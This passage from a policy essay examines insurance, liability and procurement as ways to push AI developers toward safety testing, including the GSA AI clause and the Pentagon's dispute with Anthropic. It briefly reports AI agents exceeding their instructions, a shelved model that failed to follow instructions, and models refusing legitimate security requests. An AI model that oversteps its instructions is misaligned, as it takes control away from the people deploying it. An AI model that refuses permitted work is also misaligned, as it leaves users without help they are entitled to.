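Both sides agree that someone should collect better data. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardized reports, and Trout wants insurers and others to share them. CSIS proposes a federal database modeled on aviation's system for reporting near misses. Pilots and controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year to that system, which removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties. Insurers could use a similar database to learn how often AI agents go beyond their instructions, even when nobody is hurt.

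As an example of how insurers could assess AI developers, Trout points to cyber insurers' scans of their customers' systems. But a developer's most dangerous model may be one it has not released. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models because releases were restricted and models already scored near the maximum on benchmarks. An insurer could make access a condition of cover, but a developer would agree only if it badly needed the policy.

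Trout also cites multi-factor login as proof that insurers can settle on lasting safeguards. The cyber insurance market was about twenty years old when insurers settled on that one, and Marsh McLennan's claims data on it were mixed. AI developers release new models every few months, so a safeguard that protects one model may fail on the next. Trout therefore wants insurers to start with a general safety standard as a minimum and keep testing afterward.

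### Whether crude prices would restrain developers

Trout replies that insurers can help even if they cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, because they can base premiums on the size of the company and how widely it deploys its models. A developer that expands faster would pay more, so it would bear some of the expected cost of a future disaster now. This gives developers a reason to expand more slowly, but not to test their models better.

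Premiums would have to be large to influence AI developers. Insurers told Trout they might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for about 6–10% of the limit each year. Cover of $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If an insurer offered $2 billion of cover at 10%, the annual premium would be $200 million, or 0.3% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single funding round. Trout writes that the leading developers could afford the premiums. This makes compulsory cover practical but weakens his claim that its price would slow the industry.

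AI Frontiers proposes to raise money from investors instead. A developer would sell a catastrophe bond, which pays high interest but loses its value if a defined disaster happens, and the money would go toward the damage. Investors in such bonds want several times the loss they expect. The proposal assumes a 2% yearly chance of losing the money and adds a premium of four to six times that:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

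If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million. The interest would also depend on an independent safety score, so a careful developer would pay less.

The 2% is a guess, and somebody would still have to produce the safety score that Schwarcz and Wolff doubt insurers can produce. The reward would also be small. On $100 million of bonds, the difference between 10% and 14% is $4 million a year, far less than a leading developer could lose from delaying a model. But if investors refused to buy the bonds at any plausible price, they would be signaling that they thought a disaster more likely than the developers did.

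### A compulsory policy and a shared insurer

Trout accepts that an ordinary market will not solve the problem. If lawmakers required modest cover against many AI harms, Trout expects that insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, for at least $2 billion each. The law would ban captives and the usual exclusions, such as those for biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

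Insurers told him that they would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Otherwise, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover through a joint pool. The mutual or the pool would probably have no competitors, so a broker could not take a developer to an insurer that asked fewer questions.

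A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' testing, because every member would help pay for any member's disaster. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had no such interest. The difficulty is secrecy, because the mutual's inspectors would need to see unreleased models. Trout suggests that developers could lend the mutual engineers, but companies competing for the same customers may not want a rival's engineer to examine their best model.

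### What nuclear insurance shows

Trout's model for this is nuclear power. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act clarified liability, required plants to carry insurance and backed the insurers with government money. Insurance companies formed a joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers, and utilities later formed a mutual insurer. The pool inspects each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. These surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings and the industry institute's safety index.

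The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, whereas an official report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

The record since then is harder to interpret. American power reactors have not had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about 11. Trout attributes the difference to plants becoming much safer, and reports that serious safety incidents fell by more than a factor of ten. The premiums may also have included a large margin for uncertainty, as the interest on catastrophe bonds does. If so, insurers may have come closer to the truth than optimistic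 officials because they were cautious, rather than because they knew much about reactors.

Trout also finds that insurers handle catastrophes well when they know they are covering them and badly when they never considered them. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, but insurers that covered business closures lost heavily. Before September 11, 2001, insurers included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. Silent AI cover resembles that situation, which supports Trout's proposal that insurers work through disaster scenarios in advance.

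The comparison with nuclear insurance is weakest on insurers' power to refuse cover. Utilities would not build nuclear plants without insurance, whereas AI developers have already released models with very little. A law would have to create the need for cover that nuclear insurers had from the start. Nuclear plants also have a federal regulator that licenses them and can close them, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from insurers. After inflation, the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, because the rest of the industry and the government back it for larger losses.

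CSIS adds that the United States has about a hundred reactors in known places, and an accident happens at one of them. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This difference matters less for inspection, because Trout's plan would cover a few developers, who are even easier to find than reactors. It matters more for paying claims, since an insurer would have to decide which losses came from the same failure.

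The nuclear record is therefore fair evidence for having a single insurer work alongside a strong regulator, with compulsory insurance and clear liability, but it gives little reason to think AI developers and insurers would set up a similar arrangement on their own.

### Why insurance depends on liability

Weil and Arnold point out that companies buy liability insurance because they expect to lose lawsuits. A developer that does not expect to pay for harm to strangers has no reason to insure against it. Requiring insurance does not solve this, because a liability policy pays only when the customer is liable. If courts cannot trace an attack to a model, or the law protects its developer, the insurer will have few claims to pay and little reason to demand tests.

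Some proposals would weaken liability to encourage testing. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, would let the state license independent verifiers. If a verified system caused a harm of the kind the verifier had checked for, courts would presume that its maker was not liable. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lies to the verifier or concealment of serious risks. A CSIS paper sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, calls the bill the reference text for such laws.

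Weil and Arnold consider this kind of protection risky because it would give developers a strong reason to pass the verifier's tests and much less reason to run any others, at a time when nobody knows which tests matter most. They note that a developer can already cite good practices as evidence of reasonable care. Connecticut's pilot is closer to their view, because certification there counts as evidence in a lawsuit and a court can still weigh it against what the company knew and failed to test.

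## Government and corporate buyers of AI

Government departments and large companies can also make safety testing a condition of buying a model. This requires no new law, only a contract that the seller will sign. US agencies wrote many conditions into their AI contracts in 2025 and 2026, but most concern government data and political bias. Meanwhile, the Pentagon blacklisted a developer that insisted on limits to how the military could use its model.

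### How a purchase condition works

A buyer can press for safety practices at several stages of a purchase. Before the sale, it can refuse bids from companies that lack a particular certificate or document. It can then write the requirement into the contract and ask for evidence, such as a signed statement, a test report or access for its own testers. If the seller fails to comply, the buyer can withhold payment, cancel the contract or decline to renew it. The Pentagon built all of these steps into CMMC, its certification program for defense contractors, before it suspended the outside assessments.

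The first section's model shows why this works on some sellers and not others. Suppose the buyer checks so well that a false claim never succeeds. The seller can then follow the practice and end up with *R* − *c*, or give up the sale and end up with −*sH*. It follows the practice if

*R* > *c* − *sH*

With the earlier figures (*c* = $2m and *sH* = $1m), the sale has to bring the seller more than $1 million in profit. A contractor that earns most of its income from one agency will accept almost any condition it can afford. A developer with customers all over the world can turn down the sale, and if its rivals do the same, the buyer has to drop its condition or go without the best models.

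### The White House memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos on AI in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems, meaning those that affect people's rights or safety, before using them. According to the National Law Review, agencies must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements. The agency is responsible for the testing, which covers only one use of a system. An agency might learn that a chatbot misjudges benefit claims without learning whether the underlying model can break into computer networks.

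In the other memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), OMB director Russell Vought told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at a reasonable cost. A third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and gives much more detail on what sellers must hand over. It carries out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral.

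Under Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every agency buying a language model must ask the seller for four things:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the seller's bias tests or an explanation of how the seller uses red-teaming to prevent biased answers. The memo does not call for tests of dangerous abilities. Model cards often summarize such tests, but the seller decides what to include, and the largest developers already publish these cards. Lawfare criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for not covering most existing contracts.

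The memo's penalties are stronger than its checks. It says agencies should label the requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can cancel the contract of a seller who refuses to fix a violation. The label should also help the government in a False Claims Act case, where it has to show that a falsehood mattered to its decision to pay. The government's best legal tools are therefore the ones for policing political bias. Six weeks after the memo, Vought withdrew the federal software security attestation, calling it unproven and burdensome.

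M-26-04 also has gaps. It exempts national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source license. Agencies often buy AI through resellers, and the memo acknowledges that what they can learn in those cases depends on whether the developer is willing to help. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its instructions to contracting officers in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

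### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the catalog of approved sellers that many agencies buy from. In March 2026 it published a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and after industry objected it issued a much softer version in June. The final clause took effect on October 19. The table compares some of the clause's terms across the three versions. The March terms come from the draft itself, the June terms from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the final terms from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

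| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | AI must not favor "ideological dogmas", with diversity and inclusion as the example | Same rule without the example | "Reasonable efforts" to give accurate, objective answers |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Sellers must use American-controlled models as much as possible | Some foreign-control rules don't extend to fully open models |
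| Suspending use | Until the seller fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Seller's liability for removing the AI after a cancellation | All reasonable costs | Capped, and only after a written warning | At most 25% of the order |
| Government may run its own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row comes closest to a safety-testing rule. The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Under the March draft, the seller had to provide tools for running the tests on the live system, and the government could keep the questions secret. The seller also had to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a new model before replacing the old one, or 15 days for a minor update.

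This arrangement avoids the conflict of interest in payment card scanning, because the tester works for the buyer and gains nothing from an easy pass. A seller also can't train its model to pass a test that it hasn't seen. But the clause only gives agencies the right to test, and doesn't oblige them to do so, define "safety" or set a passing score. Even an agency that tests a model may not act on the result. The Navy kept paying LOGZONE after a bad assessment.

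The tests also examine the product that civil servants use, with its safeguards switched on. They could show that an assistant invents facts or leaks documents. But they would reveal little about what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards, and nothing about a model that the developer uses only internally, as OpenAI did with one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

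Sellers report on themselves for the remaining requirements of the GSA's AI contract clause. They must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), they must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and they show compliance partly through attestations from their subcontractors. Most of the clause covers government data, including who owns it and who may see it.

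The final version of the GSA clause probably covers fewer developers than the first. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had major objections to the June draft. An Nvidia executive argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted this principle, and the duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This makes sense for protecting data, but safety testing duties should fall on the company that trained the model, which is best placed to test it. If a contractor runs another company's model on its own servers, the company that trained it may have no obligations to the government.

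Sellers who dislike the terms can also leave. According to the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the coalition's members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts. If many of them left, agencies would have much less to choose from, so GSA has a reason to compromise.

The European Commission offers public buyers a more demanding set of model contract clauses for AI, with a full version for uses that the AI Act calls high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the contract and test the system before delivery. But buyers don't have to use the clauses, and the tests cover the system's intended use, so they too would miss most deliberate misuse by strangers.

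### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

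The Pentagon can reasonably argue that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a commander can't depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic can reasonably respond that the law may not yet cover what a new technology makes possible, and that the company that tests a model knows best where it is unreliable. Sellers of AI also routinely limit how customers use it. OMB's own memo, which exempts national security systems, directs civilian agencies to collect every seller's acceptable use policy.

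Buyers ordinarily turn down companies whose terms don't suit them, but the Pentagon went further by designating Anthropic a security risk, which also affects the company's sales to other customers. Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. It had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers.

On August 27, 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one designation, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". In the appeals case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to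 consider it a national-security risk to keep building Claude into its systems, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed with the appeals ruling and was considering further review.

The dispute is also relevant to GSA's first draft, which appeared in March 2026 after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That draft would have let agencies use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing requests because of the seller's policies. It would not have required sellers to retrain their models. By June, GSA had limited the license to the purposes of each contract.

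A buyer can therefore push a developer toward weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones. Anthropic's two limits were restrictions on use rather than tests, but restricting use is one of the main ways a developer can respond to a bad test result. If a test showed that a model often misidentified targets, the obvious response would be to keep it out of weapons that fire without human approval. A developer has less reason to run the test if it expects to lose a contract, and perhaps other customers, for imposing such a limit.

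The contract gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic, which has raised hundreds of times the contract's value from investors. The designation was the greater threat because it also affected other companies that work for the military. Anthropic still didn't give way, but a smaller developer, or one with less conviction about these two uses, might have.

### What companies ask their AI suppliers for

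Large companies usually send a new software supplier a security questionnaire. They often also ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes and tests the supplier's controls over customer data. They may also ask an AI supplier for test results or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023.

To get the certificate, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, procedures for assessing risks, and regular reviews. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, which few purchasing documents cover. An outside certification firm checks that all this exists and works. The company chooses and pays that firm, as merchants do with their payment card assessors.

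The standard sets no minimum level of safety for models. A developer could follow the procedure carefully, judge a dangerous ability acceptable and keep its certificate. The chemical industry's certificates had the same weakness. Certification may still help a company that has never thought about AI risks. AIUC-1, the specialist insurer's standard, is closer to a safety test because outside evaluators attack the product itself.

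It is harder to tell how much suppliers' answers to questionnaires affect what companies buy. A questionnaire shows that a buyer asked, but not that it would have rejected a supplier over a bad answer. Suppliers know which sales they lost and why, but have little reason to publish that information.

Buyers seem to have little bargaining power with the leading developers, since even large companies accept the developers' tight limits on liability. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy GSA's combination of advance notice, early access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, but not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. Buyers have more bargaining power when they can choose among several similar models or when a small supplier depends on their business.

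### Harm to people outside the contract

Buyers ask for safety practices that protect themselves. An accounting firm choosing an AI model will worry about wrong figures and leaked client files. If the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, the firm would share that danger with everyone else, whether or not it bought the model. If the firm paid more for a model with better tests against such misuse, its choice would barely change the risk. This is the same problem as with *s* in the first section's model, except that the buyer also bears only a small share of the harm.

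Some tests serve both the buyer and outsiders. A company that gives an AI agent access to its systems wants to know whether the agent follows its instructions, because the company would be the first harmed if the agent did not. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of that kind of failure. Customers could plausibly pay for alignment testing of everyday behavior. They have much less reason to pay for tests of dangerous abilities, and some would pay to have safeguards removed. For example, a security firm that looks for software flaws may lose hours when a model refuses legitimate requests.

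A government can buy AI on behalf of the public, and it has a financial reason to do so, since taxpayers would pay for much of the response to an epidemic or a large cyberattack. A developer generally sells the same underlying model to all its customers, so a test run to win a federal contract would also protect people who never dealt with the government. A law might take years to pass, but the General Services Administration (GSA) took about seven months to go from the first draft of a contract clause to having it in force.

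In these contracts, though, the government has mostly acted like any other customer. It protected its data, reserved the right to check the answers its staff receive and, at the Pentagon, asked for fewer restrictions. A president can also change purchasing rules as quickly as they were made, and a developer that expects a condition to disappear may wait instead of hiring the testing staff needed to meet it. The government also wants to use the best models, and a stricter test is more likely to leave an agency without the one it most wants. The official who has to enforce the condition may work for that agency.
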